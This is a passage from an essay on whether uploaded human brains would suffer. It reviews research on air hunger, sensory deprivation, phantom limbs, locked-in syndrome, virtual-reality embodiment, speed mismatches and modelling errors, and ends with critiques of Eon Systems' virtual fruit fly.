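Banzett, Lansing and colleagues (1990), in *Air hunger from increased PCO2 persists after complete neuromuscular block in humans*, tested this on four healthy volunteers. They paralysed them completely with a drug, without sedation, and used a ventilator to deliver breaths of constant size and rate. Then they secretly varied the carbon dioxide in the gas while the volunteers rated their discomfort every 45 seconds. When the carbon dioxide pressure at the end of each breath was low (median 35 torr), the volunteers felt little or no air hunger. At a median of 44 torr, all four reported severe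 air hunger. They had given similar ratings at almost the same levels before the paralysis, and said afterwards that the sensation was basically the same. A second laboratory independently repeated the experiment, as *Air Hunger* notes.

The sample was only four people, but the effect was large and appeared in all of them. This is good evidence that air hunger doesn't require working muscles, so lacking muscles wouldn't protect an upload from it. It doesn't show that an upload would feel air hunger by default, because the volunteers still had carbon dioxide in their blood and their lungs were moving throughout.

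The difference between comfort and severe distress was only about 9 torr. In other experiments that *Air Hunger* describes, healthy people could tolerate at most about 6 torr above their resting level when experimenters also restricted their breathing. Working as hard as they could to breathe upset them much less. So a modest error in one simulated chemical could be very unpleasant, even if the rest of the emulation were excellent.

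People can adapt to higher carbon dioxide levels if the change is slow. Researchers raised the carbon dioxide of four ventilator-dependent patients from 27 to 41 torr over one to three days, and the level at which the patients felt air hunger rose. An upload might likewise get used to a carbon dioxide signal fixed at the wrong value. But these patients adapted to a moderate change while a machine inflated their lungs, so we can infer little from them about a permanent absence of lung signals.

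### Sensory deprivation and flotation

In 1954, the psychologists William Bexton, Woodburn Heron and Thomas Scott of McGill University in Montreal published the best-known evidence that people can't stand a lack of stimulation. They had paid 22 male students to lie on a bed around the clock and do nothing. Time's *Science* column reported during the experiment that the students got $20 a day and lay in a soundproofed cubicle, wearing goggles that let through only a foggy glow, and cardboard gauntlets over thick gloves. The students hallucinated and had trouble thinking, and most gave up after two or three days, according to an article in The Conversation. The article concludes that leaving an upload's sensory neurons silent would drive it insane, and that it would need an artificial body.

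That goes further than the experiment supports. The students could still see light and feel the mattress, their breathing and their hunger. Their input was more monotonous than absent, and Heron was interested in monotony because he wanted to understand why men watching unchanging radar screens miss things. An upload with no input at all might be worse off than the students, or better off, since it wouldn't have to spend days in a boring room wearing gauntlets.

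Later researchers got very different results from more comfortable set-ups. In *Examining the short-term anxiolytic and antidepressant effect of Floatation-REST*, Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2018) studied 50 people with anxiety disorders, most of whom were also depressed. Each floated on their back for up to an hour in a pool of very salty water at skin temperature, in a soundproof room that could be completely darkened, and 48 stayed for the full hour. Anxiety fell in all 50, by an average of 2.15 times the standard deviation of the changes, which is a very large effect. One woman had a panic attack that built over the first 20 minutes, but she stayed in the pool and felt serene by the end. Few people hallucinated, so the forum reader who expected the brain to start hallucinating quickly overstated the case. The people who did hallucinate mostly saw colours and shapes, and they liked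 them.

Feinstein and colleagues argue that the McGill work gave sensory deprivation an undeserved reputation for panic and loss of control. They add that people who spend as long as 24 hours in a dark, quiet room generally report few bad effects. But their own study of floating had no control group, and people who expect to relax may relax whether or not floating helps. The participants could also leave, talk to the experimenter over an intercom or turn on a light, and about half kept it on for most of the session. Another fifteen people made appointments but never came. They may have misjudged how floating would feel, as people often do with unfamiliar experiences, or the people who would have hated it may have stayed away.

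*The Elicitation of Relaxation and Interoceptive Awareness Using Floatation Therapy* (2018), a second trial by the same group, compared floating with watching a nature documentary. Thirty-one anxious people did each for 90 minutes, about a week apart and in either order. Floating reduced their anxiety more than the film did. It also made their heartbeat and breathing feel stronger, and some felt their pulse in their ears, eyes or the top of their head. They found it easier to calm themselves by attending to their bodies, a technique the forum writer expected to lose.

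Flotation is a poor model of a disembodied upload because the pool removes most signals from outside the body but leaves interoception, the brain's sensing of the body's inner state, with less competition. If floaters are calm because nothing outside is bothering them, an upload might be calm too. But floaters may be calm because they can feel themselves breathing, and an upload would lose that feeling. The trial can't separate these explanations, because every floater still senses the inside of their body.

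One result bears on the blood pressure example. Diastolic pressure, the pressure between heartbeats, fell by about 13 millimetres of mercury while people floated, and they were more relaxed than before. So a moderate fall in pressure needn't be distressing when the rest of the body is at ease. This is somewhat reassuring, but a signal of zero would be a much larger drop.

Repeated sessions also seem safe. In *A randomized controlled safety and feasibility trial of floatation-REST*, Garland, Wilson and colleagues (2024) assigned 75 anxious and depressed people to six sessions in a pool or a reclining chair, and recorded no serious harm from either. They designed the trial to test safety and attendance, not whether floating works as a treatment. One group could choose how often to float and for how long, up to two hours. They floated for 75 minutes on average, about once every 12 days. People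 who enjoy about an hour of quiet in a pool might feel quite differently about a decade of similar conditions that they could not leave.

### Phantom limbs

Unlike flotation, which briefly dampens signals from the whole body, amputation permanently removes the signals from one part of it. Most people who lose an arm or a leg still feel that it is there, and many feel pain in it. They may describe burning or cramping, or a missing hand that is clenched too tightly and won't open. In a milder version of this effect, a lip numbed by a dentist usually feels swollen rather than absent.

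So when the nerves from a body part stop sending signals, the brain may keep representing that part. An upload without any bodily input might feel that it had a body, perhaps one of the wrong size or in a fixed posture, rather than feel like the pure thinking thing in the forum post. Someone who dreads having no body might welcome a phantom one if it didn't hurt.

Whether an upload would feel phantom pain depends partly on where such pain comes from, which researchers still dispute. One likely source is the cut nerve, whose damaged end can grow into a tangle that fires spontaneously. An upload wouldn't have this problem, because the scan would leave out the nerves of the limbs and the engineers could hold the simulated inputs at a steady rate. Another possible source is the brain. In monkeys that lose a finger, neurons in the cortex that used to respond to it start responding to neighbouring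 skin. If such changes cause pain, an emulation whose synapses could change might develop it too. An emulation with fixed synapses couldn't reorganise in this way, although a person who had phantom pain before the scan might keep it.

Amputees are an imperfect comparison. They have usually had a serious injury or illness, which can cause lasting pain by itself, and their brains still receive signals from the rest of the body. People with a completely severed spinal cord have lost much more sensation, and many have pain in parts of the body that they can't otherwise feel. But their brains still receive signals from the face, eyes and ears, and through the vagus nerve. Nobody knows what would happen if every part of the body became a phantom at once.

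### Cortex with no input at all

Surgeons come closer to creating total isolation in a hemispherotomy, an operation for severe epilepsy. They disconnect the diseased half of the brain from everything else but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. The patient can still see, move and talk using the other half. The isolated half receives almost no signals, though in some patients it stays connected to the nerves for smell.

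Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, compared scalp recordings from ten awake children before and after such surgery. Seven had lost the connections of a whole hemisphere, and three those of a large region at the back of one. The team measured how the power S of the brain's electrical activity falls as the frequency f rises, by fitting

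log S = a + b log f.

A more negative slope b means that slow waves are more dominant, as they are in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. After the operation, the slope became more negative in the isolated cortex of all ten children. Its typical value there was between those for the second and third stages of sleep in 44 healthy children, even though the patients were awake and the rest of their cortex showed activity typical of wakefulness. Colombo and colleagues take this as provisional evidence that the isolated cortex has little or no awareness.

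The evidence from brain scans is less clear. Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026), in *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, looked for the default-mode network, a set of regions that are active together when people daydream or remember. They found it in the eight isolated hemispheres that were intact enough to analyse. They consider the network necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. Activity in the network normally falls when activity in other regions rises, but this pattern was weaker than in healthy people, which suggests that any consciousness there is reduced. The sample is small, and the method can pick up some signal from the healthy hemisphere near the midline.

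If losing all input sends cortex into something like deep sleep, the upload in the forum post might be unconscious rather than terrified. But the surgery also cuts the cortex off from the brainstem and thalamus, which keep it awake, and a whole-brain emulation would include both. An upload's brainstem might even be unusually active, if the lack of signals from pressure sensors triggered an emergency response. The surgical evidence would apply better to an emulation of the cortex alone. For a whole brain, dreamless sleep is one possibility, but an operator could not safely assume it.

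### Being unable to act

The forum writer also feared being unable to do anything. People with locked-in syndrome come close to this. Damage to the brainstem, often from a stroke, leaves them awake and able to think but paralysed, though they can usually still blink and move their eyes up and down. Most people would expect them to be miserable.

Many patients with locked-in syndrome say they are happy. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* summarises a 2011 survey by Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues, in which 72% of 65 patients said they were happy and 82% were satisfied with their personal relationships. Seven per cent wished for euthanasia. But 58% did not want to be resuscitated if their heart stopped, and only 21% spent most of the day on activities they considered important. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in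 Syndrome*, a 2023 review by Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, also notes that patients rate their quality of life higher than their carers and relatives would assume.

The good ratings seem to last, at least among patients who keep answering. *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 39 patients in 2007 and again in 2013. Nearly three quarters reported that their quality of life was stable or better, and how disabled they had been in 2007 didn't predict how they felt six years later.

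All these figures come from people who were alive, able to communicate and willing to take part, so the unhappiest may well be missing. The condition is also so rare that researchers have few people to choose from. *Locked-in syndrome in Sweden, an explorative study of persons who underwent rehabilitation* (Svernling, Törnbom and colleagues, 2019) identified ten people in eight years of a national register, four of whom took part in the interviews and questionnaires. Locked-in patients can hardly move, but they can generally see and hear, and they can feel somebody holding their hand. The surveys therefore give some reason to think that an upload could adjust to being unable to move if it still had company and a way of answering, but they provide no evidence about adjusting to a loss of sensation.

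Even someone who can communicate may not get help. In the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 25 of 51 patients were in pain, and most of those 25 had not told the clinical staff.

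## Living in a simulated body and world

Engineers could give an upload a simulated body and a simulated place to live, so it need not go without sensory input. Poor sensory input might still be distressing, for example if the body responded late or if objects looked solid but felt like nothing.

### Substrate and experienced body

A biological body keeps the brain alive and lets a person sense and act. Linssen and Lemmens (2016), in *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety*, separate these two functions. The substrate keeps the mind running, and "embodiment" is the body and surroundings that the person experiences as real. An upload wouldn't feel the chips it runs on, just as people don't feel their own neurons. The chips might sit in a warehouse in Iceland while the upload feels sand under its feet on a simulated beach or walks around Nairobi in a robot.

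Linssen and Lemmens argue that an upload would still need to experience having a body. Much of the brain deals with sensing and moving, and it contains maps in which neighbouring cells stand for neighbouring points on the skin or in the visual field. Such maps exist even in the hippocampus and the frontal lobes, which are better known for memory and planning. The early visual areas also help with imagination and attention, and the cerebellum, which helps control movement, takes part in language and emotion too. Linssen and Lemmens also cite metaphors such as prices going up and the future lying ahead, which some researchers think make sense to us only because we have watched cups fill and have walked forwards.

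This is a good reason not to delete the parts of the brain that run the body and keep the rest. It doesn't quite show that those parts need a body, since a paralysed patient still has them and an adult upload would already have learned its metaphors. But it makes trouble likely, because a brain thoroughly organised around sensing and moving may work badly with nothing to sense or move.

Linssen and Lemmens think the signals at the edge of the nervous system are simple enough for software to produce and read. An emulation could include the retina and spinal cord, and the simulated body would connect to them. But Zanichelli and colleagues note that connecting brain models to bodies and interactive surroundings is not yet standard practice, even for animals.

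### How people come to own a body, and lose it

People can quickly come to accept a new body part. In the rubber-hand illusion, an experimenter uses a brush to stroke a participant's hidden hand and a visible rubber hand at the same time. The touch soon seems to come from the rubber hand, which starts to feel like the participant's own. The usual explanation is that the brain combines sensations that probably have the same cause, such as a touch seen and a touch felt at the same moment.

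Kalckert and Ehrsson (2017), in *The Onset Time of the Ownership Sensation*, timed a version of the rubber hand illusion that uses finger movements instead of a brush. The illusion took about 23 seconds to appear among 117 healthy people, and the slowest tenth needed more than about 50 seconds. Whether participants moved the finger themselves made little difference.

Similar methods work for whole bodies. *Bodily disownership is associated with self-concept fragmentation* (Tacikowski and Ehrsson, 2025) describes an experiment on 33 pairs of friends who lay on beds wearing video headsets. When participants looked down and saw their friend's body, and felt touches that matched the ones they saw, that body seemed to be their own. People who steer a robot and see through its camera can also feel that they are where the robot is. According to Linssen and Lemmens, holding the robot over a cliff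 then makes them sweat as much as a threat to their real body would.

So an upload would probably accept a humanlike simulated body within minutes, if the signals were good. The experiments can't show how such a body would feel after years, and participants still had the heartbeat and breath of their real bodies throughout. Less humanlike bodies would be riskier. Linssen and Lemmens discuss living as a crow or a snake, and point out that the human nervous system lacks the circuits that generate the rhythms of flying and slithering.

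Delay is the best-studied way to disrupt the effect. Shimada, Fukuda and Hiraki (2009), in *Rubber Hand Illusion under Delayed Visual Feedback*, varied the delay before participants saw the touch on the rubber hand and found that the illusion was stronger at delays under 300 milliseconds. For a virtual hand that copies the participant's own movements, Ismail and Shimada (2016), in *‘Robot’ Hand Illusion under Delayed Visual Feedback*, found a stricter limit of about 190 milliseconds. At 290 milliseconds or more, according to *Multisensory and Sensorimotor Integration in the Embodied Self*, people almost stop feeling that they own the hand but still feel some control over it. An upload with a slow connection might therefore control its body competently without feeling that the body was its own.

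Delay can also make people feel detached from the body they were born with. *Trait dissociation is associated with dissociative experiences arising from disrupted multisensory integration* (Moffatt, Roel Lesur and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which healthy people watched their own arm through a headset and camera for a minute while they or a researcher brushed it. In half the trials, the video lagged by a second. The delay made the arm feel less like theirs, a form of depersonalization (feeling detached from oneself or one's body), and increased derealization (feeling that the world is unreal). It also made the brushing less pleasant, but this effect was about a third as large as the loss of ownership. A minute of this is evidently more strange than unpleasant. But people with dissociative disorders, who live with such feelings, often find them confusing and distressing.

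Participants who often felt detached in everyday life tended to react more strongly to the delay, although their questionnaire scores explained only about 12% of the variation in reactions. In a second task with shorter delays, participants began to notice the lag reliably at around 200 to 330 milliseconds. The equipment added about 134 milliseconds of its own, so the total delay was closer to 330 to 460 milliseconds.

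Tacikowski and Ehrsson tested whether losing the feeling of owning one's body also disturbs one's idea of who one is. Participants saw their own bodies being touched three seconds out of step with the touches they felt, and rated how well various adjectives described them. Someone who calls herself outgoing will usually give "sociable" a similar score, so the ratings form clusters. The clusters were further apart when the touches were out of step, and the same delay had less effect when participants were looking at a friend's body. But the people who lost the most ownership weren't the ones whose self-descriptions scattered most, so the study is only weak evidence that a badly made body could disturb an upload's sense of who it is.

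Position matters as well as timing. According to *Effects of virtual hands and feet on the onset time and duration*, the rubber-hand illusion fails if the rubber hand lies at a right angle to the real one, and weakens as the rubber hand moves further away. Linssen and Lemmens add that people stop feeling present when they see an object in one place and feel it in another. A fabric that looks different from how it feels also weakens the sense of ownership, even if the timing and position are right.

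Seeing one's body from the outside can be enough to cause symptoms of dissociation, as it did in *Out-of-body experience in virtual reality induces acute dissociation*, where 25 healthy people watched themselves through a camera placed in front of them. An operator could avoid this by letting the upload see through its simulated eyes.

Delay is also easy to avoid in a fully simulated world. The computer can pause the brain model while it computes what the body and surroundings do next. On slow hardware, the upload's whole life would run slowly compared with ours, but what it saw and what it felt would stay in sync. Delay is harder to avoid with a robot body, because the physical world can't be paused.

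### Whether the world would feel real

A simulated world could feel real. Singleton and Fotopoulou (2026) argue in *Presence Is Reality* that the feeling of "being there" in virtual reality comes from the same mechanisms as the ordinary sense that the world is real. On the accounts they favour, the brain predicts what its senses will report, and the world feels real as long as those predictions mostly succeed. If you swipe at a virtual champagne glass, you expect to feel it and see it tip over. If your hand passes through it, the world feels less real. Similar mismatches also cause feelings of unreality outside virtual reality.

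People react to virtual scenes even when they know the scenes aren't real. Their hearts race at the edge of a virtual drop, though they know there is a floor. An upload that knew its world was simulated might likewise feel at home in its kitchen. But terrifying events in virtual reality rarely cause lasting trauma, so knowing that they are virtual probably gives some protection. An upload might lose that protection because it would actually live in the simulated world, and would lose its home if its house burned down.

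Singleton and Fotopoulou rely mostly on parallels between two fields of research and call for experiments that compare the two feelings directly. If they are right, we can learn a good deal about uploads from studies of virtual reality.

### Studies of people in virtual reality

*Virtual reality can induce mild and transient symptoms of depersonalization and derealization* (Dolan, 2022) reports a randomised trial by Carina Peckmann and colleagues. Eighty healthy people played the fantasy game *Skyrim* for half an hour, either in a headset or on an ordinary screen. They filled in a depersonalization questionnaire just before and just after playing, then a day and a week later. Symptoms rose in both groups straight after the game, but more with the headset. They stayed below the level that would concern a clinician and had gone by the next day.

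Spending more time in virtual reality doesn't seem to make symptoms steadily worse. Barreda-Ángeles and Hartmann (2023), in *Experiences of Depersonalization/Derealization Among Users of Virtual Reality Applications*, surveyed 754 users and found no linear relationship between symptoms and hours of use over the previous six months. Symptoms were more common among newer users, people who had longer sessions, and younger women. People may get used to virtual reality, but those who feel strange afterwards may also stop using it, so a survey of users would miss them.

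Both studies asked how people felt in their ordinary lives, out of the headset. An upload would have no headset to take off, so if the symptoms come from moving between two worlds, it might have them only once, on arrival, or whenever it changed bodies. The survey found more symptoms among users who felt more strongly that the virtual body was theirs, which fits that explanation. *Body-technology interfaces* proposes a "virtual depersonalization disorder", in which people who have spent a long time as an avatar find their physical body foreign or inadequate. It isn't an established diagnosis. An upload that preferred its simulated body to the one it remembered would have less reason for distress, as long as it could keep the simulated one.

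The most informative long study is *Quantifying the Effects of Working in VR for One Week* (Biener, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2022), in which 16 university staff and researchers did their own jobs for five eight-hour days in a headset and another five at a desk. Half began with the headset. Both set-ups had the same keyboard and a screen of the same apparent size, so the virtual office offered no advantages. Two more people dropped out on their first day in the headset, with migraine, nausea and anxiety.

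| Average rating over the week | Virtual reality | Desk |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing (1 to 7) | 4.25 | 5.31 |
| Frustration (1 to 7) | 3.49 | 2.45 |
| Perceived productivity (1 to 7) | 4.11 | 4.89 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 46.5 | 34.4 |
| Simulator sickness (higher is worse) | 34.3 | 9.2 |

People also reported more anxiety and eye strain in virtual reality, and took longer breaks. The difference in wellbeing was clear in the mornings and afternoons but not when they sat down to start work, so a night away from the headset evidently helped, but an upload couldn't leave its simulation. Eye strain did fall faster over the week in virtual reality than at the desk, which suggests some adaptation. Heart rate didn't differ reliably between the two, although six people's recordings were incomplete.

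An upload would spend years in a simulated world, but there is hardly any evidence about longer stays in virtual reality. According to *Hold Tight* (2024), that study of a working week was still the longest as of early 2024, and the closest anyone had come to living in virtual reality was an experiment in which one person worked, ate, slept and relaxed in a headset for 24 hours. *Usage Matters* (2026) reports that sickness fades with repeated use while the feeling of being there stays about the same, and that researchers have barely studied sessions of several hours or use over several weeks.

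### Which of these problems an upload would share

Much of the distress in the office study came from the headset. It was heavy and blocked air from reaching the face. Its display had a lower resolution than the eye can perceive, covered a narrow field of view, and kept everything at one focal distance, which tires the eyes. An upload would not need to wear a headset, and its simulated retinas could receive any image that engineers could compute.

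An upload might avoid the nausea that virtual reality can cause. *Adverse Effects of Virtual and Augmented Reality Interventions in Psychiatry* says that the mechanism isn't fully known, but that the main hypotheses involve a conflict between signals from the eyes and the inner ear, which senses motion and balance. Someone sitting in a chair while flying through a virtual canyon sees movement that their inner ear doesn't detect. A headset can't switch off the inner ear, but an upload has no physical inner ear, so one program could calculate how its simulated head was moving and send matching signals to both senses.

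Engineers would have to remember to simulate the sense of balance. A simulated body with excellent eyes but no inner ear would produce a permanent conflict between vision and balance, and the effects might go beyond nausea. According to *The vestibular system in pain and embodiment*, patients with balance disorders often report depersonalization and derealization. This looks like one of the easier ways to make an upload miserable by accident, because designers of a simulated body can't ignore balance as designers of games and films can.

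An upload's body could also work but be tiresome to use. Linssen and Lemmens warn that clumsy or restrictive controls might produce "a type of claustrophobia", and that new abilities would take practice because nobody can simply plug in a skill. Computing costs might also limit the choice of bodies. The frustration scores in the office study are relevant because people were doing familiar work with slightly worse tools.

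### Would emulated people go insane?

In *Disembodied paleolithic minds will go crazy*, the economist Eli Dourado argues that better engineering won't be enough. He was answering his former teacher Robin Hanson, who expects emulated people to become a vast, cheap workforce.

1. Human minds evolved for the life of Stone Age foragers, and they change very slowly.
2. Modern life already suits them badly, and the amount of mental illness shows it.
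3. Living as an emulation would be a much bigger change than moving from foraging to an office.
4. Engineers could correct for the factors they know about, such as diet, sunlight and exercise, but for each of these there may be thousands that nobody has considered.
5. So emulated people "will almost certainly go insane", and quickly.

The second step of Dourado's argument is too weak to support his conclusion. He says that 15% of people in developed countries are severely depressed, but that is close to the share who have major depression at some point in their lives. Far fewer have it at any given time. Even if his figure were right, most people cope with a life that would have bewildered a forager. People also cope with night shifts, submarines and Antarctic winters, though those who go to such places are mostly volunteers. The locked-in patients who told researchers they were happy had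 been through a much more drastic change than the move from foraging to office work. This evidence makes near-certain insanity a surprising prediction, though it doesn't show that humans could adapt to anything.

Dourado's third step, like his title, treats an upload as disembodied. But an upload with a good simulated body could live in a flat in a simulated town, with weather and neighbours. If the copy were close, its daily life might differ less from ours than ours does from a forager's, and we would expect roughly the usual amount of mental illness. Anyone who shared Dourado's view of offices could have a forager's surroundings simulated instead.

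The thousands of unknown factors are his best point, and a little probability shows how far it goes. Let E be the environment, I everything that reaches the brain through nerves, blood and physical influences such as temperature, and B what the brain does next. If the environment affects the brain only through I, then

P(B | I, E) = P(B | I).

If an emulated brain gets the right inputs, it makes no difference what produced them. Engineers could reproduce the way a walk in the woods cheers people up without knowing why it does, provided that the simulated walk sent the brain the same signals as a real one.

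But they would need to know what the signals are, which raises a narrower form of Dourado's worry. Vision and touch arrive through nerves that physiologists understand fairly well. The blood also carries hormones, products of digestion and immune signals, and nobody has a complete list of those that affect mood. Because blood chemistry changes with what a person eats, does and fears, the simulated body would need a working physiology rather than a recording of somebody's blood chemistry. The first simulated physiologies would probably have gaps.

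Engineers could learn from those gaps and fix them. Dourado doubts that later attempts would go much better or that anyone would allow them. The second doubt is reasonable, because every failed attempt might produce a person in distress. His argument gives good reason to expect problems with early uploads, but not to think that the problems would be permanent or would amount to insanity rather than, say, low mood and poor sleep.

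### Company and speed

Even a perfect simulated town would be a bad place to live alone. People in solitary confinement have high rates of anxiety, depression and self-harm, although prisons often isolate people who are already unwell. The United Nations' prison rules forbid more than 15 days in a row without meaningful human contact. Antarctic crews, who have each other for company, do much better through months of confinement.

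Research on virtual reality for isolated people offers more evidence about entertainment than about loneliness. *Virtual Reality and Artificial Intelligence as Psychological Countermeasures in Space* (2025) reviews trials meant to help astronauts and others in confined places. Participants found nature scenes more immersive than an indoor scene or computer-rendered ones, though tastes varied a lot. When they could choose how to use the equipment, they downloaded games to play with one another. Biener and colleagues summarise an earlier study of eight-hour days in a virtual office, which found that a sense of belonging became important only during long use. Both findings suggest that scenery is a poor substitute for company.

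An upload could have company from other uploads, or from biological people who called or visited through headsets. The biological visitors might feel less as if they were with someone. *How Video Passthrough Headsets Influence Perception of Self and Others* (2024) tested headsets that show wearers their real surroundings on video, and identified "social absence", the feeling that the people around you aren't quite there, as an unsolved problem.

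Speed is a problem that no human community has ever had. An emulation runs as fast as its computer allows, and Hanson imagines typical ones running about a thousand times faster than biological people. If an upload runs s times as fast as a biological brain, then t units of outside time feel to it like

T = s × t.

For an upload running at s = 1,000, a one-second pause in a phone call lasts nearly 17 minutes, a friend's eight-hour sleep lasts 11 months, and one outside day lasts about 2.7 years. By the upload's clock, an operator who left it alone for 22 minutes would have exceeded the United Nations' 15-day limit on solitary confinement.

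The same multiplication applies to delays in the body. A robot arm that takes half a second to rise would seem to the upload to take more than eight minutes. To keep the lag below a fifth of a second for the upload, signals would have to make the round trip in a fifth of a millisecond. Light covers 60 kilometres in that time, so the robot could be at most 30 kilometres away, even if the electronics added no delay. Fast uploads would therefore have to live in simulations. Their friends would have to live on nearby computers too, because a round trip between London and New York takes about 70 milliseconds, which would feel to them like more than a minute of silence after every remark.

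A remedy is to run people who want each other's company at the same speed. A group of uploads could all run at 1,000 times biological speed and notice only that news from the outside world arrived very slowly. An upload with a biological family could run at biological speed and talk with them normally.

Switching between speeds would only partly solve the problem. An upload that worked at 1,000 times normal speed for an eight-hour day and slowed down for dinner would experience 11 months between seeing its family at breakfast and seeing them again that evening. Even if it ran at only twice normal speed for eight hours a day, it would live through 40 years during a 30-year marriage, a third more than its spouse. Some couples might not mind this difference, but they should know about it beforehand.

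Uploads could also be too slow. A person running as slowly as the Fudan team's brain simulation would experience an outside day as 12 to 22 minutes. If an uploaded parent's daughter lived another 40 years, she would die after four to eight months of the parent's experienced time. The only remedy would be a faster computer, since nobody could slow the daughter down.

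## Errors in the copy and how distress would be noticed

An upload with a good simulated body could still be miserable if its brain model were wrong. A badly wrong model would probably produce no recognisable behaviour. The errors that matter most for distress are smaller ones that leave the upload able to talk, remember and find its way around.

### What could be wrong in a working model

Modellers have to estimate the strength of each synapse, and many of their estimates will be wrong. Small, unrelated errors may not matter much. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 equal inputs, each about 20% too strong or too weak at random. The errors mostly cancel, so the total is off by about 20%/√1,000, or 0.6%. But if the modellers used a faulty rule for converting a synapse's size into its strength, all 1,000 inputs might be 20% too strong. The total would then be 20% too high, both in this neuron and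 in every other neuron modelled with that rule.

A shared error like this could cause seizures. If each spike in a network triggers m more spikes on average, and m is below 1, one spike leads to

1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m)

spikes in total before the activity dies out. When m is 0.95, that makes 20 spikes. Synapses that are 4% too strong raise m to 0.988 and the total to 83, and at 6% too strong m passes 1 and the activity keeps growing. Real brains have inhibitory neurons and other safeguards that make them more stable than this. Still, drugs that weaken inhibition can cause seizures in healthy people, so it is reasonable to expect them in a badly balanced emulation. Many seizures make people unconscious, which might spare an upload any distress while they lasted, but some seizures in the temporal lobe begin with sudden, intense fear.

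Errors affecting mood could be harder to notice, for example if the modellers misjudged the level of dopamine. Some people with Parkinson's disease start gambling compulsively when they take drugs that imitate it. Even a small local disturbance can cause severe distress. In 1999, doctors in Paris described a woman with Parkinson's and no history of depression who began to weep within seconds of their switching on an electrode deep in her brain. She said she no longer wanted to live. The despair lifted less than 90 seconds after they switched the electrode off. She could talk throughout, so an upload in the same state might pass most tests of whether its model worked. But the rest of her brain was working much as usual, whereas an early upload might have many faults at once, and nobody knows how they would combine.

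If a model's synapses can't change at all, the upload can't form lasting memories. People with severe amnesia vary a lot in how much their condition upsets them. Henry Molaison, who lost the ability to form lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, was mostly placid. The musician Clive Wearing, who lost it to an infection in 1985, was often distraught and wrote in his diary again and again that he had just woken up for the first time.

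A model whose synapses do change may change them by the wrong rules. Suppose that use adds an amount g to a connection's strength w each day, while a fraction d of the strength fades:

w(t+1) = w(t) + g − d·w(t).

The connection's strength settles at w = g/d, where the gain and the loss balance. If g and d are both 0.01 in the original's brain, it settles at 1. Suppose the scan captures that strength perfectly, but the modellers set d to 0.008. The upload's connection starts at 1 and rises gradually towards 1.25. It is 1.4% too strong after a week and 24% too strong after a year. These numbers are invented, but they show how an upload could pass every test in its first week and become anxious or apathetic over the following months. Its family might put the change down to boredom or grief.

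Noise is another possible source of error, since a neuron responds slightly differently each time it gets the same signal. *Misbehaving Machines* (Shores, 2011) cites research suggesting that this variation helps brains learn and estimate uncertainty, so a model without it might learn badly. Shores also suspects that the brain's randomness is "wild", Benoit Mandelbrot's term for processes with rare, extreme events that have unpredictable later effects, and that software might not reproduce it. Programs already generate noise with similar statistics, so the harder problem is probably finding out how much noise each part of the brain needs. Shores worries too that chance would eventually make even a perfect emulation very different from the original, but that difference wouldn't in itself make the upload unhappy.

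### The first uploads

The first uploads would be the most likely to have these faults, because their makers would have the crudest scans and no earlier human uploads to learn from. Experiments on emulated animals could reveal a tendency to seizures, but they would be much less useful for detecting reflective distress, because a mouse can't report that its memories seem to belong to someone else.

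Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, warns in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that flawed early scans might produce "brain-damaged emulations we have a duty to take care of". For emulated animals, his *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) proposes a principle of analogy. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* explains this as assuming that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original, and treating it accordingly. That seems a sensible minimum, but a faulty emulation might need more care than its original did.

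Sandberg applies similar reasoning to switching off a damaged human upload. If doctors may not let a biological person in the same condition die, he argues, the operator may not "pull the plug" on the upload. BioEdge reports his view that this could leave us with many emulated patients who are expensive to run, don't help improve the technology, and have no realistic chance of a cure. Gizmodo quotes him on uploads that have rights but whose existence isn't worth experiencing, or who can't express their wishes. He asks whether we should end their lives or store them indefinitely.

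### A lifelike fly

A virtual fruit fly that went viral in March 2026 gives good reason to doubt that engineers could catch a faulty copy by watching how it behaves. In a video from Eon Systems, the fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae when dust builds up, and then eats. Michael Andregg, the company's chief executive, called it "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026). He added that nobody knows what the fly experiences, but that his team takes the possibility that it has experiences seriously and is working to give it a rich environment.

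Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more cautious account. The company joined an existing model of the fly's brain to an existing model of its body, which has 87 joints and moves in a physics simulator. The two run in a loop:

1. Software converts events in the virtual world into activity in the matching sensory neurons. Sugar on a leg, for example, activates taste neurons.
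2. The brain model calculates its response over the next 15 milliseconds.
3. Software reads a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry signals from the brain to the body, and translates their activity into commands such as "turn left" or "groom".
4. The body carries out the command, which changes what the fly senses next.

The body came with controllers that move its six legs, which engineers had trained to imitate walking flies. The brain model only determines when they start and which way the body goes. Eon Systems compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals. Its staff chose by hand how strongly each neuron's firing should affect the body. The simulated visual system has so little influence on behaviour that the company calls its activity "decorative". Hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing, so the fly would presumably react to sugar the same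 way however much it had eaten.

The 91% figure seems to come from earlier tests of the brain model, before it had a body. In its launch announcement, reprinted by Human Progress, Eon gives a figure of 95% for the same bodiless model. Neither number measures how closely the fly in the video resembles a real fly.

The harshest criticism of Eon's simulated fly came from people who want emulation to succeed. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that a body already programmed to walk can turn almost any signal into a step, even the output of a random number generator. The fly's surroundings are also so simple that there may be only one sensible action at each moment, which makes it hard to tell whether the brain model is determining its behavior. Carboncopies Foundation holds that an upload must match the animal's internal activity and carry the memories or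 synaptic strengths of a particular individual. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says that any random network connected to the body in this way might have produced a walking fly. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, concedes that the fly isn't a full copy and says he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

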